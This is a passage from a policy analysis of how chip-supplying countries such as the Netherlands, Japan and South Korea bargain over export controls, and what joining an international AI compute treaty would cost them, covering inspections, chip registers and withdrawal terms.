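| January 2023 | President Biden raises immersion machines with Rutte; later that month the two governments conclude an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands announces licensing for ASML's three most advanced immersion models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML keep shipping them until January 2024 |
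| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over some less advanced ASML models |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands starts licensing the less advanced models itself |

Matching rules came 23 months after the American request, even though the talks covered only one class of machine and one target country. MIRI thinks a joint American and Chinese halt might give the world a couple of years before another developer caught up. An agreement that took as long to negotiate would use up most of that time.

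In the meantime ASML sold far more to China, whose share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. China's share of immersion machine sales rose from 26% to 45% over the same period. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. In 2024 China bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold. China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

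Dylan reports that the scale of these shipments surprised the Dutch government, even though it had licensed them. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. If a government can lose track of one company's exports of machines that cost tens of millions of euros each, a compute agreement would need a shared register of chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

### Whether the Dutch had leverage

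Dylan first makes the case that the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own companies before it asked the Dutch to do the same, which Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called a "down payment". The American toolmaker Lam Research suffered most. These controls met a Dutch demand, because the Dutch had long complained that American tools were helping Chinese chip factories manage without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch toolmaker ASML also gained time to sell to China. The American rule of October 2023 may have helped the Dutch government too, because it could tell China that it had no choice.

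Dylan finds the case against Dutch leverage stronger. Washington must have expected the 2022 controls to hurt Chinese chip production, or it would not have imposed them. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable for Dutch controls in advance, so the delay in imposing them was part of the deal. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. They held back mainly because Biden valued alliances, and several now think they should have pushed harder.

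The outcome fits the former officials' account, though they may not want to admit that an ally worried them. The Netherlands ended up with roughly the sales restrictions that Washington wanted. It kept some freedom over its oldest immersion machines and over repairs to machines already in China, but Congress is now trying to remove that freedom. The restraint that Dylan describes also came from goodwill towards allies, which a different president can withdraw.

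### Japan and South Korea

Washington needed Japan in the same deal because Nikon is the only other company that makes immersion machines. Japan agreed in January 2023 and on 31 March announced licensing requirements for 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The rules took effect on 23 July. They did not name China, but they left it off a list of 42 friendly destinations to which exporting was made easier. Japanese sales to China rose too. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, got about a quarter of its revenue from China before the controls and nearly half in the first six months of 2024.

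In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made chip-making tools but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, because their rules were similar enough to the American ones. Both countries had kept formal authority over their exporters by adopting much the same policy as the United States.

South Korea's chipmakers needed American permission to keep their existing plants in China running. SK Hynix makes about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung makes a similar share of its flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an. The United States first gave both companies one-year waivers to bring American tools into these plants, then made the waivers open-ended in October 2023. In August 2025 it announced that the waivers would end on 31 December, and just before that date it granted licences for 2026 only. The companies can maintain the plants, but the United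 States has said it does not intend to approve expansion or technology upgrades.

The licences came during a severe memory shortage, which should have strengthened South Korea's position. That leverage may be why Washington didn't let the plants run down, although less Korean memory would also have raised prices for American buyers. Either way, South Korea now has a weaker right than it had in 2023, and Washington can ask for concessions each time the licences come up for renewal.

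### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which members of both parties in Congress introduced in April 2026, would leave allies much less room to negotiate. It would give them 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. Stanciuc explains that if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Biden administration, by contrast, could choose whether to coerce an ally.

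The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. It would also restrict whole companies, so that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and SMIC could not buy tools for an older plant and move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

Rules on servicing chip-making machines could matter more than rules on selling them. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect China's advanced tools to stop working within a year without this help. Nobody has tested the estimate, and Chinese engineers would try to keep the machines going. If the estimate is even partly right, suppliers keep some control over machines they have already sold. Members of an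 agreement could use that control against a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left.

The Netherlands has lobbied against the MATCH Act, a U.S. bill that would further restrict ASML's exports, but has not publicly threatened to withhold chip-making machines from American customers. Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice over the bill by June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called rules that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners".

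Dutch lobbying against the US bill affecting ASML may now be having some effect. Congress has tied the bill to the annual defence budget, which it wants to pass before the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the bill too broad and has said that it may slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned another trip to Washington in December to argue against the bill. Gallego still expects Congress to support tighter limits on China, so the Dutch may get only a narrower or later bill.

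### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while it was disputing the MATCH Act. The US State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. Its members include most of the countries a compute agreement would need, so it is the closest thing to an existing club of suppliers.

| When they signed | Members |
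|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July 2026 | Italy |

That makes 26 countries and the European Union, though published counts differ slightly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Other lists treat Taiwan, Canada and Estonia as observers. The Netherlands took part from the first month, initially as a "non-signing partner", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*.

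In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, members state shared beliefs and intentions but promise very little. They intend to strengthen cooperation on economic security and to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own. The declaration has no inspections, reporting duties or complaints procedure, and its promises are too vague for an inspector to check.

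France nevertheless held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica. On 27 March, EU governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate, because France would have voted against it. Paulic reports in *France requests more time* that France feared the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests under American-led governance. France replied that seven other governments had taken the same position, according to Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026). By June, France was describing Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe.

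Several governments also asked whether membership would limit the EU's control over exports and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe could face Washington together. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding. The EU, which includes ASML's home country, signed in late June after three months of resistance had produced this assurance. France has not signed separately.

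Most members also endorsed an American view of regulation that would make a compute agreement harder. In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

A smaller group of ten, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, went further on supply chains in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. But it creates no common list of controlled goods or binding limits on exports, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week.

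The only project that resembles verification is a cargo-tracking system, starting in Panama, on which the State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million. It would authenticate shipments cryptographically and flag suspicious ones. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no confirmation by mid-November that anyone had received the money or started work. Bean thinks such tracking could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. The system could become part of a chip register, but it would check exporters and shippers and would not show whether a member government was keeping its promises.

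### How China pushes back

China objects that the initiative is an exclusive group. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the members of politicising the AI supply chain. China's trade measures have had more effect than its statements.

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Chipmakers use both metals. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either in August, when the rule took effect, but the Dutch and Japanese controls stayed in place. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it tightened its rules further. Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needs for cars.

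China put more direct pressure on the Netherlands over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips that the Chinese company Wingtech owns. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, because it feared the loss of technology and production. On 4 October China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages about 70% of its products. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and Honda had to cut production in North America. China began to allow some exports in early November. On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing the order, the Dutch government suspended it under this pressure but kept its restrictions on ASML.

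Chinese controls on rare earths had the largest effect. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and some car factories in Europe, Japan and the United States had to pause production. In October it announced that it would also license foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chips. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The United States changed its policy within weeks of China's threat, a clearer result than in any of the Dutch, Japanese or Korean disputes.

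### American parts in foreign machines

Dylan attributes the weakness of the Dutch position to ASML's dependence on the United States. The light source for its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego. Other parts come from California, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The chips inside the machines come from American designers who use American software.

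These links allow the United States to use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table" during the Dutch talks. The 25% threshold for American content had protected the Dutch sale in 2018, but in October 2023 Washington cut it to zero for some of ASML's machines, so any American content brought them under American export controls. The United States can change the reach of its law much faster than ASML can replace a supplier.

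Dylan proposes three conditions for leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace what the supplier controls. Withholding it must hurt the leading power more than the supplier. The supplier must also be able to survive retaliation, including in other areas such as finance and defence, long enough for the pressure to have an effect. The table applies these conditions to bargaining with the United States.

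| Supplier | Hard for the United States to replace? | Would the United States lose more? | Could the supplier survive retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (lithography) | Yes, for many years | Probably not, because ASML would lose its business | Unlikely, given its American parts and alliance |
| Japan (materials and tools) | Partly, because American firms make some competing tools | Probably not | Unlikely, given its reliance on American defence |
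| South Korea (memory) | Yes, while the shortage lasts | Possibly, for a year or two | Doubtful, given its American tools and reliance on American defence |
| China (rare earths) | Yes, for several years | Yes, for as long as factories lack substitutes | Yes, as it showed in 2025 |

Among the allies, South Korea comes closest to having strong leverage, because AI companies cannot expand without its memory chips and Micron alone could not supply them. But that leverage depends on a shortage that new factories should eventually relieve.

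American leverage over allied companies can also weaken. Some former officials told Dylan they had hesitated to use the foreign direct product rule because allied companies might redesign their machines without American parts. The MATCH Act would give those companies a stronger reason to try. Redesigning lithography machines would take many years, since ASML would need a new light source and much else.

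### How fast China is replacing foreign suppliers

A supplier that cuts off a customer gives that customer a reason to look elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that further limits would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but there is some support for his warning. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, reported in January 2026 that 35% of the equipment China's chip industry uses is domestically sourced.

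China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was also testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine in 2025.

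The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for several years on imported immersion lithography machines. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a chip made with a denser version of that process in a Huawei phone, but it was still behind the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC began mass-producing in 2020. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was preparing to make HBM3, an older generation of memory than the one in Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output of AI compute is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, which suggests that these efforts are far from replacing imports.

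China had subsidised its own toolmakers for years before the controls, but the controls made Chinese fabs more willing to buy Chinese tools, because they could lose access to foreign suppliers and repair crews. IO+ reports that China now provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, down from nearly a third last year. Chinese substitutes may explain part of the fall, but Chinese fabs had also stocked up earlier, and AI has increased demand elsewhere.

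A Chinese EUV machine would weaken the suppliers' leverage over China much more than their leverage over the United States, which is very unlikely to buy one. Around 2030, the Netherlands might therefore lose its ability to deny China advanced chipmaking but remain essential to American companies. Belfield's plan, which leaves China out at first, depends on the suppliers acting before then. An agreement that includes China depends less on early action, because inspectors could monitor Chinese toolmakers too.

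### Refusing a sale and shaping a treaty

In all of these disputes, the United States wanted its allies to stop selling something. The record supports the view that it can assemble a group of countries to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, as Belfield's plan requires. It counts against Davidson's hope that suppliers could threaten to sell to China, because the United States could cut off the American parts that the machines need. The middle-power coalition's embargo on the United States would face the same problem.

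A compute agreement would also need inspectors inside the factories, and only the South Korean government could let Chinese inspectors into a South Korean memory plant. The United States could use tariffs or the licences for the Chinese plants to press South Korea to agree. That would take time, and China would have to trust inspections that South Korea had accepted under pressure. A supplier country that can refuse entry therefore has a say in how inspections work, even if it is too weak to win a trade dispute.

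This leverage depends on the kind of agreement. Under Belfield's safeguards, companies would still want as many chips as they could get, so a supplier that held up production would hurt everyone. Under MIRI's draft, any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the agreement might cap production anyway. The United States and China would then lose little if a Korean plant stopped, while South Korea would lose most of the income from it. A supplier could still threaten to sell to countries outside the agreement, but both governments would oppose it together. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage before the United States and China agree to a halt, while AI companies are still competing for chips.

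The MATCH Act will soon provide some evidence of how much leverage chip-making countries have. If Congress dropped the 150-day deadline or the servicing rules, and its members gave Dutch opposition as the reason, the Netherlands would have changed American policy. A delay because Congress ran out of time would be much weaker evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if Congress passed the bill, the Netherlands missed the deadline, and Washington kept supplying ASML with parts. For South Korea, a sign of leverage would be Washington replacing the yearly licences with a permission that it cannot easily withdraw.

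Evidence of chip-making countries' leverage over a treaty would have to come from the talks between Washington and Beijing. If the two governments invited the Netherlands or South Korea to help write the rules for monitoring factories, that would suggest they thought they needed that country's consent. It would be stronger evidence if they accepted the same inspections at home, without a veto, because a supplier country had made that a condition of opening its own plants.

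## What a country gives up by joining

MIRI's draft treaty gives the fullest account of what a member would be agreeing to, because it sets out the duties article by article. Articles V and VII fall mainly on countries with data centres, Article VI on countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, and Article XV on any country that wants to leave. These duties are stricter than those in Belfield's or Trager's plans, so they show the upper end of what a member might have to accept. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that most of the enforcement measures were slight variants of one another. They did not assess legal or commercial costs or the loss of sovereignty, but they warned that these could stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

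### Duties for countries with data centres

Registering chips is the easiest duty for large companies, which already know what they own. It is harder to apply to universities, start-ups and hospitals that have a few dozen chips and have never reported them to anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A government can find the large ones by their cooling equipment in satellite images. The small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings, so it would have to find them through compulsory declarations, sales records and visits.

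Article V of the draft allows 120 days for the search, but the plan in an appendix would take much longer. Scher and colleagues plan to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A country that followed the appendix would miss the Article V deadline, and its rivals might mistake the delay for concealment. Governments would have good reason to get the longer timetable written into Article V.

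Clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to another site. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work this way. The burden would be heavier for a hospital that may not send patient records off-site, or a laboratory whose chips process data from a nearby instrument. The host country would also need spare buildings and power for the chips. If it still had too many sites to monitor, the inspecting agency could tell it to merge them further.

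The 14 days' notice for moving chips applies even within a country. It would rarely delay an expansion, because companies order new chips months ahead. Repairs would be more awkward, because a company could not return a faulty chip to its manufacturer until the agency agreed.

Article VII allows the agency to use resident inspectors and cameras, and to limit the chips' speed, numerical precision and rate of data exchange. If the agency decides it cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, and the draft sets no time limit on the shutdown. For a country that has borrowed to build data centres, the shutdown clause is the most expensive in the treaty. The host must also open any suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving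 the site.

The agreement covers military and intelligence data centres, although sensitive sites can have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair. A country whose chips are all in commercial data centres would have the weakest case for lighter treatment.

Governments already accept constant inspection in some industries. The United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. The American inspectors work for their own government, and IAEA inspectors work for an international agency. Under MIRI's draft agreement, however, a medium-sized training run in India or the Emirates would need written approval from an American and a Chinese representative at the site.

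### Duties for countries with chip plants

Under Article VI, inspectors follow AI chips from the plant to the data centre, and any plant without approved monitoring must stop making them. The article gives plants no grace period comparable to the 120 days for data centres, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. If the treaty took effect before the annex was ready, every AI chip line in Taiwan and South Korea would have to stop. Korean memory makers could offset some of the loss by selling more ordinary memory, which is also scarce. Both countries would still want inspectors trained and procedures tested before the treaty began.

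Under the draft, the whole Executive Council must approve sales of chipmaking machines, even within one country. The draft also restricts ordinary chips. It forbids unauthorised sales to non-parties of "advanced" chips, which it defines as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That process dates from about 2011, and read literally, the definition covers the processor in almost every recent phone. The restriction on chip sales would cost exporters little if nearly every country joined, but a great deal if a market the size of India or Brazil stayed out.

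Scher and colleagues intend the Council's cap on yearly AI chip production to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. They do not say how the Council would divide a quota among countries, so TSMC could lose sales to plants in mainland China or gain sales from them. The draft does not guarantee any producer a share. A producer with a guaranteed share might do fairly well, because scarcity would raise the price of each chip.

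### What inspectors would have to see

Before a monitored training run, the agency's staff would examine the developer's code and data under supervision and could not take data or storage devices away. However, the agency can ask for copies of the model during training and when it is finished. Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives, while Article XIII bars members from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not specify which article prevails, and a French or Korean developer would need to know before handing over a model because its main competitors are American and Chinese.

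According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could check that a chip plant makes no more chips than it is allowed to and makes only authorised designs. Neither check requires knowing the plant's recipe, the sequence of exposures, gases and temperatures that turns a wafer into chips. But counting chips can reveal the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Chipmakers guard this figure because it largely determines their costs.

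Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and reports a yield of 70%. Inspectors would expect 420,000 working chips and 180,000 rejects. If the true yield were 75%, the plant could hide 30,000 good chips among the rejects. Inspectors would have to test the rejects to rule that out, which would reveal the true yield. The draft's rule on certifying the destruction of broken chips seems to require this kind of testing.

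Inspectors could instead stay outside the fab. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and could weigh or X-ray large vehicles, but they did not go in. That worked because a missile needs a large vehicle. Gate checks could miss AI chips, because a thousand bare ones would fit in a briefcase. But the chips would be of little use until they were joined to memory and packaged, so a second count at the few plants that do advanced packaging could replace some of the access to the fab.

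Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison, because centrifuge designs are both commercial secrets and useful for making weapons. In the early 1980s a group of countries that included the Netherlands, Japan and the United States worked out inspection rules with the IAEA. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year at short notice, and otherwise they measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. The Netherlands has accepted these inspections at its enrichment plant in Almelo for about forty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) similarly lets a company cover equipment and switch off screens before inspectors enter. Such protections do not always satisfy industry, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose its biotechnology companies' secrets.

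Data centres pose a harder problem than either. Inspectors cannot check a training run unless they, or a machine they trust, handle the code and data that make the model valuable, whereas they can weigh uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspecting side supplies and operates so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them, supervises the operators, blocks radio signals and searches people on their way out. The computers take in the developer's files, rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared job, and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

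Baker and colleagues would also attach monitoring devices to the AI chips. As in Aarne and Petrie's plan, open designs and random inspections would guard against hidden functions. On-site inspectors would have escorts, as they do in nuclear arms control. The most precise version might need one device per chip, while using one per server rack would require far fewer devices but leave more room for cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world without placing a device on each chip or server. This method would not reveal an undeclared cluster.

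Most of this equipment does not exist yet. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a similar combination of single-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that all sides have checked. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, people would have to do the verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as invasive, whereas video inspection is relatively invasive only during set-up.

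How much secrecy a country loses therefore depends on when it joins. A country that joined this year would have foreign inspectors among its servers, while one that joined in five years might be monitored mostly by sealed devices. MIRI wants an agreement soon, so the first members would give up the most secrecy. They could ask for a clause under which resident inspectors leave a site once the agency has approved devices to replace them.

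### A country with a one-gigawatt data centre

A Gulf or Asian state might host a one-gigawatt site, about the size of Google's project at Visakhapatnam. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the site would hold about a million of them, or more with newer chips. The chips would cost $30 billion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use. The figures that follow are rough estimates for this imaginary site.

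If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the rate on which MIRI's limits are based, the whole site performs 10^21 a second. The table shows how quickly the site would reach the thresholds in several proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list two ceilings higher than MIRI's: 10^25 FLOP in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 FLOP in separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

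| Size of training run | What the threshold means | Time for the site to reach it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI: inspectors must approve anything larger | 10 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI: ceiling for further training of older models | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI: ceiling for new models | 17 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ceiling | Just under 3 hours |
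| 10^26 FLOP | Belfield: developer must notify its government | 28 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ceiling | 12 days |

Under MIRI's draft, the site could not train anything close to a leading model. A 100-day run on all its chips would exceed the ceiling by a factor of more than 8,000. Smaller national projects could still go ahead. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a short piece of text), so the ceiling would allow a new model with 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. The country could also train an existing model with 100 billion parameters on another 170 billion tokens of Arabic or Hindi. Both projects would need the inspectors' approval and could use only methods on the agency's list.

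The site could still run finished models for very many people. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to produce each token. If the chips worked at a tenth of their training speed, the site would produce around 43 trillion tokens a day, or more than 5,000 for every person on Earth. To prevent secret training, the agency might split the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. With groups of 128 chips, an example Scher and Thiergart give, the site would have about 7,800 groups. Each would have enough memory for a model of several trillion parameters, so most customers might notice little difference.

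How much revenue a site loses depends on who uses it. If the owner rents out 70% of the available hours at $2 per chip per hour, the site would bring in about $12 billion a year. If customers had used 30% of the rented hours for training that the treaty forbids, about $3.7 billion of that would be at risk. The owner could offer those hours to people who only want to run models, but every other large data centre would be doing the same. If rents fell by 30% as a result, the site would lose the same $3.7 billion even if it resold every hour.

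The treaty might also save the owner money. MIRI's draft restricts research into faster chips, so the site's hardware would go out of date more slowly. If chips that would have lasted four years stayed in use for eight, the average cost of replacing them would fall from $7.5 billion a year to $3.75 billion, which would cancel the loss. Physical wear might prevent the chips from lasting that long, but forecasts of ruin for data-centre owners should account for the possible saving.

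Routine paperwork would be cheap by comparison. If 5% of the chips failed each year, the site would lose about 140 a day and need roughly 2,000 spares, worth $60 million, to cover the 14-day wait for approval. An order to switch off would cost far more, about $1 billion a month in rent. The risk of such an order has grown since MIRI wrote its draft, because more capable models make permitted use harder to tell from forbidden use.

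Much of this money would never have reached the host country, because an American company would probably own the chips. The host earns rent, taxes and payment for electricity for as long as the chips run. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year brings in about $440 million. The government itself would mainly have to give up future plans. It could not build a national laboratory to compete with the leaders, and any promise of early access to new models would lose its value. If it had planned to grow from one gigawatt to five, it would need another four million H100-equivalents from a world supply that the Council might have capped.

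The host also could not make all of these concessions alone. American rules already restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, so the host would probably need the US government's consent before letting Chinese inspectors in. Belfield's safeguards would require the host to give up much less, because developers could still rent the site for large, supervised training runs.

### A country that exports chipmaking machines

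An equipment maker's sales depend on how fast its customers expand. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of machines a year to advanced chip plants. In this invented example, a third of the machines replace old ones, a third add capacity for AI chips, and a third add capacity for other chips. If the Council stopped the growth of AI chip production, the company would lose a third of its sales, or nearly $7 billion a year, even though the world would still make as many AI chips as before. AI chips take up a small share of advanced wafers, but they account for a larger share of new capacity because their output is growing quickly.

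The other $13 billion would also be at risk. The same machines make phone processors and AI chips, so the Council could claim a say over almost every sale. China could block the sale of a machine to Taiwan, and the United States could block a sale to China, as it does now by pressuring the Dutch. Maintenance income would be steadier, because existing plants would still need engineers and parts.

The restrictions on research might do more damage than the lost sales. Article VIII covers "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", and the agency may ban such work or allow it under supervision. ASML's business consists largely of developing the next machine. It is also unclear from the draft whether a Chinese laboratory could finish its own EUV machine, which would be an advance for China but not for the world. If it could, a Chinese competitor could catch up while ASML was barred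 from advancing. A Dutch negotiator would want the ban to cover reproducing existing technology as well as developing new technology.

### The cost of leaving

A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The NPT and the CWC contain almost the same wording, but they require much less of a country that withdraws.

| Treaty | Notice | What the departing country must give up |
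|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months | Nothing under the withdrawal clause |
| CWC | 90 days | Nothing further; members must already have destroyed their chemical weapons |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and equipment for making advanced chips |

The departing country must send this hardware to a place the Council approves or disable it permanently, while inspectors watch. The draft's rules on the use of force would still apply to the country after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record". North Korea's exit from the NPT shows why they want them. It left in 2003, kept its reactor and the plutonium it had made, and tested a bomb in 2006.

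The nearest precedent is in trade agreements rather than treaties. American nuclear cooperation agreements let Washington demand the return of equipment it has supplied if the buyer ends IAEA safeguards. This right covers only what the seller provided, whereas under MIRI's clause a country would also lose what it had itself built or paid for. The draft has no provision on compensation.

If the country left, the owner of the one-gigawatt site would lose chips that cost $30 billion. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of wanting to leave while the chips were new should therefore count about $3 billion as part of the cost of joining. South Korea would lose far more. Because "advanced" begins at 28 nanometres, the clause would cover the machines in nearly all of its modern memory plants, including those that make nothing for AI, and one new plant costs $15–20 billion. South Korea could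 not leave in practice, so it could reasonably ask that the clause cover only equipment used for AI chips, though the same machines can often make other chips too.

A country determined to build superintelligence would probably ignore the clause and keep its hardware, so the clause would mostly constrain governments that leave for other reasons and still obey the law. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that do not depend on compliance. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew. A Gulf or Asian country could offer to host these data centres. It would gain tenants and influence, but in a crisis it would face a nuclear-armed state that wanted its hardware back.

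## Which inducements have brought countries into restrictive agreements

A country that accepts duties this heavy will want something in return, and older agreements show what governments have offered. The NPT promised its members help with civilian nuclear technology. The CWC and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer members money and extra time to comply. A Cold War export-control group made licences easier to get for countries that copied its rules. Since 2025 the United States has tried some of these methods with AI chips.

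It is hard to prove that an inducement made a country join, because governments usually have several motives and many give up things they never wanted. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

### Help with nuclear power

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help them develop it promise to do so. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and 62 states signed it that day. It took effect in March 1970, had more than 90 members by 1975 and now has about 190.

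Article IV of the NPT sets no amounts or deadlines for the help it promises, and countries outside the treaty could get much of the same help. The IAEA gives technical assistance to its own members, including India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Until 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed sales to countries outside the treaty as long as inspectors could check the equipment sold. The group then adopted a stricter rule, but exempted India from it in 2008.

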